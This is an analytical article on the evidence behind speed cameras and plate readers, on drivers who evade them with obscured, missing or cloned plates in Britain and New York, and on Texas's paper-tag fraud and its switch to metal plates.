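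DOT made a simpler comparison of streets that got cameras in 2022. Between 2021 and 2023, deaths and injuries fell by 3% on those streets but rose by 11% on stretches of the same roads more than a quarter of a mile from a camera. The department describes this as 14% fewer casualties, although dividing 0.97 by 1.11 gives a reduction of 13%. Drivers who brake for a camera and then speed up again could have made the comparison streets more dangerous, which would make the cameras look more effective than they were. NYU Tandon's *NYC speed cameras take six months to change driver behavior* also reports a 14% reduction in crashes, based on a study of more than 1,800 cameras between 2019 and 2021.

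Studies from other places support the same conclusion. Cochrane's *Do speed cameras reduce road traffic crashes, injuries and deaths?*, a 2010 review by a network that assesses medical and public health research, covered 35 studies. All 28 that measured crashes found fewer after cameras were installed, with reductions of 8% to 49% near the cameras. The reviewers rated the studies as moderate in quality at best and thought them too different to combine into a single estimate.

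Authorities often put cameras where many crashes have recently occurred, and some of those places would have had fewer crashes anyway. A later paper, *Do speed cameras reduce road traffic collisions?*, used statistical methods meant to account for differences between sites and still found reductions of as much as 15% on average. The evidence leaves little doubt that cameras prevent crashes, and New York's results suggest they can do so with a $50 fine and without identifying the driver.

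### Plate readers and crime

The evidence that plate readers reduce crime is weaker. A speed camera leads to a penalty without anyone chasing the car, while a plate reader's alert about a stolen car helps only if an officer is free to respond.

Lum, Hibdon and colleagues (2011), in *License Plate Reader (LPR) Police Patrols in Crime Hot Spots*, tested whether patrols with plate readers deterred crime in general or car crime in particular, using a randomised trial in two neighbouring jurisdictions in Virginia. CEBCP's *Micro Places*, part of a catalogue of policing research kept at George Mason University, rates the trial as very rigorous and records "no evidence of an effect". The rating is not independent, because Lum works at the university, but a researcher has little reason to exaggerate the rigour of a trial with a disappointing result.

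Koper, Taylor and Woods (2013), in *Randomized Test of Initial and Residual Deterrence From Directed Patrols*, tested plate readers in Mesa, Arizona. A squad of four officers worked for 15 two-week periods on randomly chosen stretches of road, using plate readers on some routes and checking plates by hand on others. With the readers, the police checked eight to ten times as many plates, got nearly three times as many hits for stolen vehicles and recovered twice as many of them. The Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy classes the effects on crime as mixed. Car theft did not decline, so thieves either didn't know about the extra risk or didn't care.

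Both trials tested readers on patrol cars, but most of the current argument is about fixed cameras, which monitor a road all day. In City Journal, Mourtgos and Adams, two criminologists and former police officers, describe a 2026 working paper that they believe is the first rigorous evaluation of fixed cameras. They compared 216 police agencies that had activated the cameras with 1,800 control agencies. In the year after activation, vehicle thefts fell by about 11% relative to the controls. Other property crime did not fall as much, which makes it more likely that the cameras caused the drop in thefts.

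The share of vehicle thefts that police solved rose by about 16%. An increase of that size would raise the 2023 national rate from 8.2% to only about 9.5%. The rise also began before the cameras were switched on, and the researchers accept that some departments bought them as part of a wider effort against car theft. That effort could explain both the higher share solved and the fall in thefts. Police didn't recover noticeably more stolen cars, though they typically found the ones they did recover about six hours sooner.

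Flock Safety states that it did not pay for the study or influence its results, but it supplied the records of when agencies activated their cameras. That seems reasonable, since hardly anyone else would have the dates. The company's own research deserves less trust. In 2024 it announced that its cameras help solve 10% of reported crime in the United States, a figure based partly on a survey of its customers (Flock Safety's *How many crimes do automated license plate readers (ALPRs) solve anyway*). Flock employees did the research, and two academics oversaw it. One of the academics, Johnny Nhan, later said he "would have done things much differently" (404 Media's *Researcher who oversaw Flock surveillance study now has concerns about it*).

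An earlier study of Charlotte, North Carolina, shows how such claims can lose their statistical support. Koper and Lum found in 2019 that the police had become better at solving car thefts and robberies in the areas with the most fixed cameras. Reason Foundation's *Automated license plate readers require scrutiny—and due process* recounts that the improvement was no longer distinguishable from chance once the researchers allowed for differences between the cases.

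### Owners the city can't reach

A fine's effect also depends on whether the authority can make the owner pay. Half of New York's speed-camera notices in 2023 went to vehicles registered outside the city. Many of these were registered elsewhere in the state, and others in New Jersey, Pennsylvania and further away. The city can usually find out-of-state owners' addresses and post them a notice, but it has much less power over those who ignore it, because a state can suspend only the registrations it has issued. According to the Manhattan Borough President's Office, New York had a mutual enforcement agreement with Massachusetts but none with New Jersey or Pennsylvania.

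Even finding the owner of a foreign car can require a special arrangement between countries. Under a 2015 directive, EU countries can search one another's registers for the owners of cars caught speeding, but Britain lost that access after leaving the EU. Knowing the owner's name and address also doesn't give a foreign court a reason to collect the fine.

Some owners avoid the consequences in their home state. In Vital City, the researchers who studied New York's cameras describe a loophole in how the state handles unpaid tolls. The motor vehicle department links the debt to the plates instead of the owner, and the debt stays with those plates when they are surrendered. A driver can therefore avoid losing the registration by turning in the plates and getting new ones.

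### Identified every time

Of the 2.46 million vehicles that New York's speed cameras caught in 2023, 74% got only one or two notices. DOT takes this as proof that drivers learn quickly. In Washington, DC, about 70% of drivers who get a speed-camera ticket get only one, according to WTOP's *Which DC speed cameras gave the most tickets last year* (2026). Many of these drivers may have learned to slow down, but others may rarely speed or rarely pass a camera.

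The drivers who keep getting notices matter more for safety. DOT's figures imply that the 68,881 vehicles with ten or more notices, under 3% of the total, received about 19% of all notices. The department also found that vehicles with more than 20 notices in a year were five times as likely as an ordinary driver's vehicle to be in a crash that killed or severely injured someone. The cameras are therefore quite good at identifying dangerous cars, but the city responds by fining the owner another $50.

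Sussman and Trotter (2026), in *The Man With a Thousand Speeding Tickets*, describe the most extreme case they could find. Since June 2023 an Audi in southern Brooklyn has collected 1,130 tickets for speeding and 29 for running red lights. At least 140 of the speeding tickets came from one corner, next to a school. The car has a genuine New York plate, the cameras read it, and the authorities know whose it is. In one 12-month period it received 626 speeding tickets, which would come to $31,300 in fines. A police officer who stopped the driver for speeding could have put at least four points on his licence each time, but the camera tickets carry none, and his licence is still active. Sussman and Trotter found no evidence that he has seriously hurt anyone with the car.

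A 2020 New York City law required owners with 15 or more speed-camera tickets in a year to take a safe-driving course or risk having their car impounded. According to Vital City, the city enrolled only 1,605 drivers against a target of 5,000, and impounded the cars of 1.7% of those who didn't comply. The programme has since expired. Robbins (2026), in *Even More New Yorkers Are Driving Like Absolute Sociopaths*, cites an analysis by the campaign group Transportation Alternatives which found that more than 16,500 drivers had received at least 16 tickets by August 2026, already 12% more than in all of 2025.

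The state's next attempt, which became law in May 2026, targets the car. Owners who get 16 school-zone speeding tickets in 12 months will have to fit all their cars with a device that stops the cars from exceeding the speed limit. Several other states have passed similar laws for repeat offenders, according to *States Are Forcing Speed-Limiter Devices on 'Super Speeders'* (Hurd, 2026). The device suits a system based on plates because it limits the car's speed whoever is driving, so the city doesn't have to identify the driver.

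The device won't work on everyone, partly because it must have a button that lets the driver override it temporarily, and nobody has yet decided for how long. A bill before the City Council would start the programme on 26 May 2027, but Kuntzman (2026) complains in *Cycle of Rage* that most members had not signed on by late November. An owner who doesn't install the device faces a fine of $1,500 to $2,500 for the next camera ticket. New York can also revoke the car's registration, but only if the state issued it. Sussman (2026) reports in *Super-Speeder Law Takes One Big Leap Forward* that 32% of drivers with more than 16 tickets have plates from other states.

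## Hidden, missing and cloned plates

The Audi in Brooklyn kept getting tickets because it had a genuine plate that cameras could read. Other drivers evade tickets, and drivers were evading them long before there were cameras. In 1918 a newspaper called plate offences "an almost general violation" in San Francisco. The worst offenders covered their plates in grease and dust, defaced them or mounted them too far from the tail lights to be read at night. In 1935 officials in Paterson, New Jersey, arrested several hit men who had smuggled plates out of a Trenton prison, where inmates had secretly made duplicates of other people's plates. If a witness had reported the plate number of a car used in a murder, the police would have gone to the wrong owner. Miriam Pinski, a transport researcher, describes both cases in a history of plate evasion.

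An obscured plate, like the greasy ones in San Francisco, is still on the car, but the person or camera checking it can't read it. The checker was a policeman in 1918 and is usually a camera today, so the plate may look normal to a person. A coating or film that changes how the plate reflects infrared can remove the contrast that many plate readers need. A bystander like the one in Berkeley could still read the number and remember part of it.

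A missing plate leaves nothing to read, but a police officer can see at a glance that it is missing. A cloned plate, like those from the Trenton prison, carries the genuine number of another vehicle. A camera reads it correctly and the register supplies a real name and address, but they belong to someone who had nothing to do with the offence.

| Plate | What the camera records | Who gets the penalty notice | What an officer sees |
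|---|---|---|---|
| Obscured | A vehicle with some or all characters unreadable | Usually nobody | Often a normal plate |
| Missing | A vehicle without a number | Nobody | No plate |
| Cloned | A clear number | The keeper of another vehicle | A normal plate |

An obscured plate can also get an innocent keeper into trouble, because changing one character may produce another vehicle's number. British and American counts of "ghosts" are not comparable, because the British term "ghost plate" usually means an obscured plate, while New York's "ghost cars" include those with fake, mismatched and missing plates.

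### Where "one in fifteen" comes from

The most quoted British figure is that one vehicle in fifteen has a plate designed to evade cameras. Fraser Sampson, then Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, used it in his October 2023 letter to the transport secretary, attributing it only to "one recent estimate".

The estimate probably came from Tony Porter, a former Surveillance Camera Commissioner. A month before Sampson's letter, *Mr Loophole issues urgent warning over ‘foolish’ number plate offence* (Chapman, 2023) described a report that Porter had prepared for ministers. The report used a camera on a dual carriageway at Gatwick, where 41 of 683 plates had some kind of technology to defeat plate readers. Chapman's article presented this as one in fifteen vehicles in the UK. Highways News' *“Two million” doctoring number plates to avoid ULEZ* gave the same result as 6% and scaled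 it up to the whole country in the headline.

Auto Express' *New tech to crack down on drivers using 'stealth plates'* treats the Gatwick figure and Sampson's as separate estimates, which would make them support each other. They seem unlikely to be separate, given how closely the numbers and dates match. Sampson and Porter also know each other's work, and both signed the Vehicle Identification Group's *Letter to Sarah Coombes* (2025), which urged the MP to push for reform.

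Forty-one out of 683 is 6.0%, which is closer to one in seventeen. The 683 plates all came from one road near an airport, so they were not a random sample of British traffic. If they had been, the true share could plausibly be from 4% to 8%. The share on a typical road is probably lower, because roads near airports carry many taxis, and the College of Policing's *Identifying ghost license plates* (2025) records that taxi drivers at Manchester Airport used obscured plates to avoid a parking fee.

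In December 2025, the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Transport Safety's *Ghosts on the road* (2025) broadened the claim. An all-party group is an informal group of MPs and peers without the powers of a select committee. A summary of the report's findings warned that one vehicle in fifteen may carry "modified, non-compliant plates", which include ghost plates. A plate can break the rules because of its font or spacing and still be easy for a camera to read. However, a passage of the report quoted in Regtransfers' *UK's flawed number plates system "a threat to national security"* states that about one plate in fifteen "may be illegible to ANPR cameras". The Gatwick count does not quite support either version, since a plate treated to defeat cameras may still be legible to them.

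Press coverage then dropped the remaining qualifications. IoTA's headline, *MPs warn one-in-15 vehicles have illegal number plates* (2025), referred simply to illegal plates, and The Independent's *Widespread misuse of number plates jeopardises road safety* credited the estimate to "researchers". Jervis's *New AI ANPR camera tech exposes UK 'ghost' number plate epidemic* still repeated the figure in September 2026.

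The RAC, a motoring organisation, paid for the inquiry together with the British Number Plate Manufacturers Association and the Motor Insurers' Bureau. The bureau compensates the victims of untraced drivers, so it would save money if fewer drivers were untraceable. The association's members could gain from the inquiry's proposal to have fewer firms selling plates. These interests are a reason to want better evidence than 41 plates on one road, though they don't make the inquiry wrong about the problem.

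### What people have counted

The inquiry followed a trial in Birmingham, in which West Midlands Police and Redspeed International used cameras designed to spot obscured plates. Over two weeks, the cameras detected 4,335 uses of such plates by 2,961 vehicles, according to Road Safety GB's *Operation Phantom exposes thousands of illegal ‘ghost plates’ in Birmingham* (2025). IoTA reports that all the detections were made at a single location.

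The published results do not include the number of vehicles that passed the site, so nobody can calculate a rate from them. They would match one in 15 if about 4,600 vehicles passed each day, which is not many for a main road in a large city. If 20,000 passed, about one in 65 had an obscured plate. Redspeed makes the cameras and benefits from a high count of obscured plates. It is unclear whether anyone checked the detections by hand.

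The trial is better evidence that police records miss most offences. In all of 2024 the West Midlands recorded 590 plates that broke the regulations, according to Highways News' *Drivers making themselves ‘invisible’ to speed cameras*. The cameras found more than seven times as many in a fortnight on one road. Police forces that answered freedom of information requests recorded 21,683 incidents involving illegal plates in 2024, according to Road Safety GB's *Thousands of drivers using illegal ‘ghost plates’ to dodge speed cameras* (2025), but such totals mainly reflect how hard the police looked.

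The rate can vary a lot between groups of drivers. The RAC's *Parliamentary group uncovers widespread number plate illegality, putting national security at risk* reports that 41% of the licensed London taxis that Transport for London (TfL) checked had non-compliant plates. Taxi drivers pass charging points all day, so they have more to gain from an unreadable plate than someone who drives to the shops. The share fell to 38% in later checks, which the RAC takes as a sign that enforcement was working. But TfL checked only about 1,000 vehicles the first time and 800 the second, so the difference could easily be chance.

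In March and April 2025, New York City Council investigators surveyed more than 3,500 parked vehicles on 50 blocks, according to the Council's *Investigation finds vehicles with ghost plates are most prevalent in the Bronx* (2025). Of these, 768 did not have New York plates. There were 126 vehicles with a plate number that had no registration on record or belonged to a different vehicle, and another 64 had no plates. A further 48 had temporary or dealer plates from other states, which may be legal.

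In total, 190 vehicles had mismatched or missing plates. They made up a quarter of the vehicles without New York plates, but at most 5.4% of all the cars surveyed. That percentage is close to the Gatwick figure, though the two surveys measured different things. The Council chose police precincts where officers issued a high share of summonses to out-of-state plates, so the share across the whole city is probably lower. The total excludes any cars with fake New York plates. The share varied widely by borough, with 73 out of 242 in the Bronx and one out of 73 in Manhattan.

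Vehicles with mismatched plates owed $667 each on average, compared with $268 for other out-of-state vehicles. Most of the gap arose because a smaller share of their fines had been paid, not because they had been fined much more for driving and parking. The Council found that 63% of the fines on matched vehicles had been paid, but only 16% of those on mismatched ones. These percentages imply total fines of about $725 per matched vehicle and $795 per mismatched one, a difference of only 10%. The mismatched vehicles did have 49% more speed-camera violations in school zones, so their drivers may have been more dangerous even though their total fines were similar.

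Missing plates are the easiest kind of evasion to see, and the Comptroller's audit found that they account for many of the speed-camera events New York has to reject. The city has not done much about them. Streetsblog NYC's *No License Plates, No Problem* (2024) reports that New Yorkers made more than 51,000 complaints in 2023 about parked cars without plates, and that the sanitation department removed 1,821 cars in response. The department said it had removed others through a joint programme with the police. Some of the complaints were probably about the same car, but drivers without plates still had little reason to worry about where they parked.

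### A Golf that stayed at home

Lawrence (2026), in *The number plate cloning crimewave you can't avoid*, describes how penalty notices began arriving at her family's house in north London on 24 April 2026, after somebody put their car's number on another Volkswagen Golf. Police cameras caught the other car doing 57 mph in a 40 mph zone on 21 April, and 47 mph in a 30 mph zone five days later. Its driver also went through the Blackwall Tunnel three times without paying the £4 charge, and each trip led to a £180 penalty. About three notices came each day, and the penalties soon totalled more than £1,200.

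TfL, the Metropolitan Police, Lewisham Council and a private parking firm had all sent notices, and the family had to answer each separately because persuading one did not cancel the others' penalties. Every evening for a week, the family downloaded traffic-camera pictures and looked for differences between the cars. Theirs had a sunroof and different wheel trims, so they photographed it and filled in forms to send with the pictures. Their photographs were little use against the tunnel penalties, because the camera images showed hardly more than a blurred plate in poor light.

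The authorities would not accept doorbell footage of the Golf parked outside the house. One police photograph showed part of the face of a heavily built man at the wheel, but Lawrence found that looking different from him was no defence either. By mid-May she had won one appeal, but new notices were arriving faster than she could get the old ones cancelled.

Ben King's case lasted longer. In December 2022 he began receiving parking tickets from two London councils, although he had never driven in London and his hire car had been outside his home in Reading, nearly 40 miles away. He worked from home, so he had no office record to show where he had been. It took him six months to fight off nearly £1,000 in fines and the threat of bailiffs, he told BBC News in *Thousands hit by fines from cloned car plates*. Redbridge Council said he had failed to provide the necessary evidence, and Newham,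 the other council, said it always cancelled a penalty when a driver could provide evidence of cloning.

In practice, the keeper has to prove that the car was somewhere else. The keeper is better off in a speeding case, because speeding is a criminal offence and the prosecution must prove it. But ignoring a demand to name the driver can itself be an offence, even if the car in the photograph was never the keeper's.

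Authorities have a reason to ask for proof, since otherwise any driver could escape a fine by claiming that their plate had been cloned. But the usual case for making keepers pay doesn't apply to Lawrence, who had no control over the other Golf and no way of finding its driver. The authorities had the photographs and could have compared the cars before sending her a demand.

She could have changed her number for £80, but she would have had to send off the car's registration document for up to six weeks, when she needed it for her appeals. A new number would not have cancelled the penalties she already had.

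Reporting a cloned plate can lead the police to stop the victim's own car. When the authorities identify a cloned number, they add a marker to the police national computer and plate-reader databases, according to GB News' *Number plate scams on the rise*. Both cars have that number, so a camera can trigger an alert for either. Jo Leach, a teacher trainer in Torquay, reported that someone had probably cloned her newly bought second-hand car, and police then stopped her several times. She began keeping the crime reference number in the glove box. The stops ended after a few months, but she never learned why.

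### How many keepers this happens to

London councils cancelled 22,450 fines because of cloning in 2021 and 36,794 in 2023, an increase of 64%. They also issued 20% more fines, so cancellations per fine rose by about 37%. TfL, which runs London's low-emission charging zone, told BBC News that cloning had accounted for a steady 0.4% of its cancelled or issued penalties since 2020. Its cancellations for the zone rose 69% in the five months after the zone expanded in August 2023, but a larger zone would produce more fines, and so more cancellations, even if cloning were no more common.

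These figures are counts of fines, and one cloned car can collect dozens. At Lawrence's rate of three a day, a car would reach 30 in ten days. If every cloned car in 2023 had produced 30 cancelled fines, about 1,200 cars would account for the London total. But that total excludes keepers who paid to end the matter or lost their appeals.

Reports to the authorities give a closer count of victims. The DVLA received 11,394 reports of cloned plates in 2025, some of which may have been administrative errors. Avon and Somerset Police's *vehicle-cloning reports* (2026) lists 1,137 reports through the force's online form in 2024, 1,335 in 2025 and 659 in 2026 up to 13 August. At that pace the 2026 total would be about 1,070, a fifth lower than in 2025. Cloning may have become less common in the area, but the force also changed the form several times to get better evidence, and a more demanding form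 could deter some people from reporting.

### One number in two places

A camera reads a cloned plate as it would a genuine one, so the police have to compare the reading with other information. One way is to look for journeys that no car could have made. If cameras record the same number in Edinburgh at ten o'clock and London at eleven, a single car would have had to travel at about 400 mph, so either two cars have the number or one of the readings is wrong.

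This check works much less well when the cars are close together. If software flags any journey that would need an average speed above 100 mph, two readings ten miles apart must come within six minutes of each other to be flagged. If each car passes four cameras a day, at random times over 14 hours, there are 16 pairs of readings to compare, and each pair has about a 1.4% chance of falling within six minutes. The software would find an impossible journey about once every four days. If the cars were 100 miles apart, the window would be an hour, and the software would find about two a day.

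Innocent keepers who drive the least are the hardest to clear this way. Lawrence's car hardly moved on weekdays, so it passed few cameras, and the other driver seemed to stay within London. The software therefore had little to compare.

Misreads also create impossible journeys. If a camera in Edinburgh gets one character wrong, a London car can appear to be in Scotland. Someone therefore has to check the photographs before treating a pair of readings as evidence of cloning. Even when both readings are correct, they do not show which car has the false plate.

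Another check is to compare the vehicle with the make and colour recorded in the register. A number issued to a blue Ford should not appear on a white van. New York's investigators found their mismatched plates this way. The check catches a careless driver who uses whatever number is available, but not somebody who copies the number of a nearly identical car, as happened to Lawrence. An honest driver can fail it if the register is out of date.

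A roadside stop can show whether a plate has been cloned, because an officer can check the VIN as well as the plate. It is also the only one of these checks in which the police meet the driver. The Metropolitan Police identified 464 cloned vehicles in the year to June 2023, which led to 217 arrests or other action. The number of vehicles identified is small compared with the tens of thousands of fines that London cancelled, though some of those vehicles may each have incurred many fines.

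New York has tried stopping and seizing cars on a larger scale. Its task force reported more than 4,000 vehicles impounded, 40,000 summonses and 900 arrests in 2024, according to Streetsblog NYC's *GHOSTING*. Streetsblog argues that the Council's survey shows the effort achieved little. The survey did find many ghost cars, but the Council had no earlier count from the same streets, so the number could have been falling.

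### Plates that only look normal

The simplest way to check for an obscured plate is to look at it the way a camera does. In October 2024 Greater Manchester Police began using handheld infrared viewers, after two constables saw them used in West Yorkshire. If an officer can read a plate by eye but characters disappear in the viewer, a camera would probably have trouble reading it. Manchester City Council bought 60 viewers for £8,100, or £135 each.

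By September 2025 the force had identified 230 vehicles with obscured plates, 130 of them registered in its own area. Some had been involved in armed robberies and burglaries or belonged to sex offenders. The force reports vehicles from outside its area to other forces and puts markers on them so that officers elsewhere will stop them. The viewers don't work properly in daylight, so officers can use them only in the evening and at night.

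The College of Policing lists the practice as "untested". The 230 vehicles show that officers can find obscured plates with a viewer. But nobody has compared Greater Manchester with a similar area that did not use viewers, so it is unknown whether fewer drivers now obscure their plates. The force has trouble even counting the resulting fixed penalties. The claim that obscured plates nearly always go with a more serious offence is also doubtful, because the examples include dodging fines and officers tend to check vehicles they already suspect.

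In a trial lasting about three hours, Surrey Police used software that compares live camera pictures with vehicle records. The software sent alerts to six officers within 30 seconds, with a description of the vehicle and its real number. Highways News' *NOW Wireless completes ‘ghost plate’ detection trial with Surrey Police* reports that officers stopped every vehicle the software flagged, confiscated the plates and issued 16 penalty notices, with no false positives.

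The result is promising, but 16 vehicles are too few to show that the software is reliable. A system that was wrong one time in ten would still get 16 in a row right nearly a fifth of the time. The account appears to come from the supplier, and it doesn't include the number of obscured plates the software missed. Surrey also had six officers waiting for the alerts, which few roads normally have.

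Enforcement would need fewer officers if cameras could read obscured plates. The Birmingham cameras could tell 2,961 vehicles apart, so they must have recovered many of the numbers or recognised the vehicles in some other way. TfL has issued more than 4,200 fines since it acquired more cameras of this kind in July 2023. As these cameras become common, drivers may find new ways to defeat them, but the authorities would have a photograph of the offence if a driver relied on today's methods.

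### Britain's response in 2026

British penalties give drivers close to a ban a reason to obscure their plates. Speeding brings penalty points, but driving with an obscured plate brings only a fine, usually £100 and at most £1,000. Using a cloned plate can bring up to two years in prison and an unlimited fine, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Vehicle Number Plates*.

In January 2026 the government began consulting on tougher penalties. The Department for Transport's *Proposed changes to penalties for motoring offences* (2026) asked whether drivers with an incorrect, altered or false plate should get penalty points, and whether police should be able to seize their vehicles. It asked the same about vehicles with no current keeper on record, which are just as hard to trace even when the plate is genuine. The department did not state a preference.

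Penalty points for hiding a plate would remove the advantage of doing so to protect a licence, but only for drivers the police can identify. Seizing the car works whoever is driving, and would stop it from being used the next day with new plates. But seizure is a severe penalty for someone who bought a second-hand car without noticing a film on the plate, so officers would need some discretion. The department proposes to copy the existing rules for uninsured cars, which let officers decide not to seize a vehicle.

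The chance of being caught probably matters more than the size of the fine. If two million vehicles had evasive plates, and each of the 21,683 incidents recorded in 2024 had led to a £100 fine, the average cost to a driver would have been about £1 a year. If only a fifth as many vehicles had them, the average would have been about £5, little more than the charge for one trip through the Blackwall Tunnel. Raising the fine to £1,000 would help, but it would not deter drivers who expect never to be stopped.

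On 5 September 2026 the government announced money for a National Roads Policing Coordination Centre, which is meant to help police forces in England share intelligence and data. The Department for Transport's *Crackdown on illegal number plates with new government funded roads policing team* also describes a planned trial of goggles for spotting unreadable plates. The roads minister, Justin Madders, told people with illegal plates, "We will catch you", but none of the trials so far supports a claim that strong. The government had still only consulted on the penalties.

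Helen Wells, a criminologist, is working with the centre to help evaluate new initiatives, according to Keele University's *Keele criminologist helping shape national response to illegal number plates*. She could start by having cameras count all passing vehicles, not just suspicious ones, on ordinary roads as well as near airports. Repeating the count after a period of enforcement, and on similar roads without enforcement, would show whether drivers had stopped using obscured plates or were merely avoiding the officers.

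## False plates from weakly controlled issuers and sellers

A driver who clones a plate uses somebody else's number, and that person may notice. For several years, a driver could avoid that risk by buying a Texas paper licence tag that had its own number and an entry in the state's database under whatever name the driver chose. An officer who looked up the number would find a record, and no other keeper would get the bills.

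A plate is genuine if an authorised issuer produced it, whether or not the record behind it is true. A tag made on a home computer is a forgery, and a lookup will usually find nothing or a different car. If a licensed dealer prints a tag for an invented buyer, the tag is genuine but the record is false, and an officer won't discover that by examining the tag. A stolen plate can be genuine and have an accurate record but be on the wrong car, so officers also need to compare the car with the record.

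### How Texas dealers printed tags

Texas dealers used to give each buyer a paper tag, valid for 60 days, to use until the metal plates arrived. A used-car dealer needed a state licence, which cost about $800. The dealer then logged in to the eTAG website, entered the buyer's details and the car's VIN, and printed the tag on ordinary paper. According to the indictment described in U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Texas' *Three charged in nationwide scheme to sell hundreds of thousands of fraudulent tags*, dealers could enter any vehicle, buyer or VIN. They could also create logins for other people, whom the state did not vet.

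Criminals therefore applied for licences with no intention of selling cars. In November 2021 NBC DFW, a Dallas television station, obtained the state's count of the tags each dealer had issued. Most of the largest dealerships around Dallas and Fort Worth had issued fewer than 10,000 that year. Freeman Auto Sales had issued 110,000 in four months, or about 900 a day. It had sent the state photographs of its banner at a small Houston car lot. Sergeant Jose Escribano, whose unit of Travis County constables led the investigation of tag fraud in Texas, went to the lot and found no dealership there.

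The constables also posed as buyers. They gave an online seller a reporter's name, the VIN of a car that did not exist and the address of AT&T Stadium. The seller was willing to enter all this in the state's system, though the constables did not complete the purchase. Another driver told Escribano he had paid $80 for his tag.

People other than the registered holders seem to have used some of the accounts. A dealer called Kasniels printed more than 236,000 tags in less than three months before the state revoked its licence. The day after the revocation, MK Auto Finance started printing, and it produced more than 33,000 tags in nine days. The people listed as MK's owners said somebody had used their details to get the licence, according to NBC DFW's *Texas DMV Boss Deflects Blame for Paper Tag Debacle*. Another company, MIR Motors, believed that someone else was using its login.

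### Why the state was slow to act

The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles would have exposed the sham dealers if it had compared the tags in its own records with applications for title, the document that proves ownership. A dealer who sells 17,000 cars should file roughly 17,000 applications. But until 2021 state law did not allow the department to deny a licensed dealer access to the tag database, according to *HB 3927*, the House Research Organization's analysis of the bill that removed the ban. The department first had to revoke the dealer's licence, which was a long process.

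The system also accepted VINs that could not be real. In December 2019, police officers told department officials that dealers were getting tags for VINs containing full stops. NBC DFW obtained a recording in which Jeremiah Kuntz, then head of titles and registration, said "We could lock that out". He added that dealers complained when he tightened the controls, and that some trailers did have unusual VINs. One dealer later got 13,000 tags with bogus numbers.

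The department stopped people from typing in special characters in 2020, but dealers could still upload them in a file until December 2021. It didn't restrict the system to legitimate VINs until August 2022. Even that check doesn't confirm that the dealer has the car, since anyone can copy a real VIN through a parked car's windscreen.

Kuntz's concern about dealers had some basis, because a buyer who can't get a tag can't legally drive the new car home. But the state let the convenience of honest dealers outweigh a problem that police had shown it in detail. It also knew little about the people it was licensing. When federal prosecutors charged one seller, Emmanuel Padilla Reyes, investigators were not certain of his real identity, partly because the department did not fingerprint dealers (KPRC 2, a Houston station, 2022).

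### How many tags

The best-supported figure covers only one scheme. In May 2021 prosecutors charged Reyes and two others with selling more than 580,000 tags, which is the source of the claim that three people sold half a million. A year later, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas' *Another indicted in nationwide fraudulent car buyer paper tag scheme* reported a fourth defendant and a total of over 700,000. In July 2025, when a judge sentenced Reyes to five years in prison, the same office's *Illegal alien sent to prison for role in nationwide scheme to sell fake tags* gave the total as "over 550,000". Prosecutors have not explained the differences. But the state's system had logged the tags, and every one was fraudulent because the dealerships sold no cars.

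The Travis County constables attributed more than 1.2 million tags, a third of those issued in 2021, to dealers they had investigated for fraud. That count may include tags for some real sales, and it leaves out forgeries and tags issued by dealers the constables did not suspect.

The largest of these estimates is a count of cars. *New law banning temporary, paper license plates takes effect July 1* (Willis, 2025) cites data from 2021 showing that at least 1.8 million cars had no real plates and that the state was losing $125 million a year in registration fees. That is about $69 a car, close to the price of a year's registration, so somebody probably calculated the loss from the number of cars, in which case it isn't independent support for the 1.8 million.

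The constables' figures make 1.8 million look too high, at least for any one time. If 1.2 million tags were a third of the total, dealers issued about 3.6 million in 2021. Each lasted 60 days, so on an average day only about 600,000 would have been valid, including those of honest buyers. The 1.8 million may count tags over a whole year, or include many expired and forged ones. There may also have been far fewer cars than tags. A driver who never registers a car needs six tags a year, so 1.2 million illegal tags could have kept as few as 200,000 cars on the road.

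Crime figures need similar care. *The Impact of Fraudulent Temporary Tags to Harris County*, from the Harris County Office of County Administration, reports a 306% rise in criminal incidents involving fraudulent tags between 2016 and 2021, but its more detailed account describes them as incidents involving a vehicle with any temporary tag. The number of tags printed in the county, which includes Houston, rose almost ninefold over the same period, so more incidents would have involved them even if their drivers were no more likely than others to be involved in crime.

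### From false records to forgeries

Cutting off dealers worked quickly. In January 2022 the department's board let staff block a suspected dealer at once. Two weeks later a Travis County corporal told NBC DFW that criminal dealers had been issuing 25,000 tags a week and were now issuing hundreds. The department then limited each dealer's tags according to its title applications, earlier tags and years in business, and from September 2022 it required fingerprints, still without changing the tag itself.

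Some of the fraud moved to the state's 30-day permits. Applications for them rose as dealers issued fewer tags, and the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles began asking applicants for identification, insurance and a safety inspection. The department's *Texas Temporary Tag Fraud, Abuse, and Misuse* (2022) describes this change and a redesigned tag with a new watermark, a QR code and confidential security features.

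Forgers copied the new tag within weeks of its release in early 2023. Police in Grand Prairie, near Dallas, told NBC DFW that most of the counterfeits they found imitated it, and they seized a fake about every ten minutes during a six-hour operation. These forgeries were easier to expose than Kasniels' tags because an officer could look up the number and find that the state had not issued it for that car. But an officer who judged the tag by its appearance got little help from a printed watermark or QR code.

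Thieves may also have turned to metal plates. *License plate theft in Houston on the rise after statewide changes* (Miller, 2023) reports that Houston police recorded 516 stolen plates in the first three months of 2023, up 45% from 355 a year earlier. Police linked the increase to the tighter rules on paper plates, but two quarters in one city are weak evidence.

### Metal plates from July 2025

In 2022 a Grand Prairie officer, Brandon Tsai, died in a crash while chasing a car with fraudulent tags. His police chief, Daniel Scesney, helped draft House Bill 718, a law to abolish most paper tags, which the Texas governor signed in 2023. "You can't email a metal tag," Scesney said in CBS News' *Texas law to replace temporary paper license plates with metal ones*. The law did not take effect until 1 July 2025 because the state needed time to build a tracking system. Independent dealers had also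 worried about running out of metal plates, according to CultureMap Fort Worth's *New Texas law lets Fort Worth car dealers hand out real license plates*.

State prisons make the plates, and a warehouse ships them to dealers. Each dealer has a quarterly allocation and can order more after using half of it. A dealer who sells a car assigns a specific plate to it in the state's system and files the title application electronically. Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *House Bill 718* also requires dealers to keep plates in a locked room, or in a safe or steel cabinet bolted to the floor or wall. Paper is still used for a few purposes, such as a five-day permit for driving a car home after a private sale.

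The main gain from metal plates is that a dishonest dealer can no longer produce 5,000 in a day, as Kasniels once did with tags. He has only the plates the state has sent him, and the state knows their numbers. But a metal plate can still be registered to false details. CBS News reported that every plate would now be linked to a name and address, but the tag that the constables nearly bought would also have been linked to a name and address, and the address was that of a stadium. The state has to rely on fingerprints, title applications and inspections to deal with false details.

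A later law, Senate Bill 1902, creates a small new risk that dealers will sell genuine plates on the black market. A dealer who takes a car in part exchange may put its ordinary plates on another vehicle within ten days, and otherwise must destroy them.

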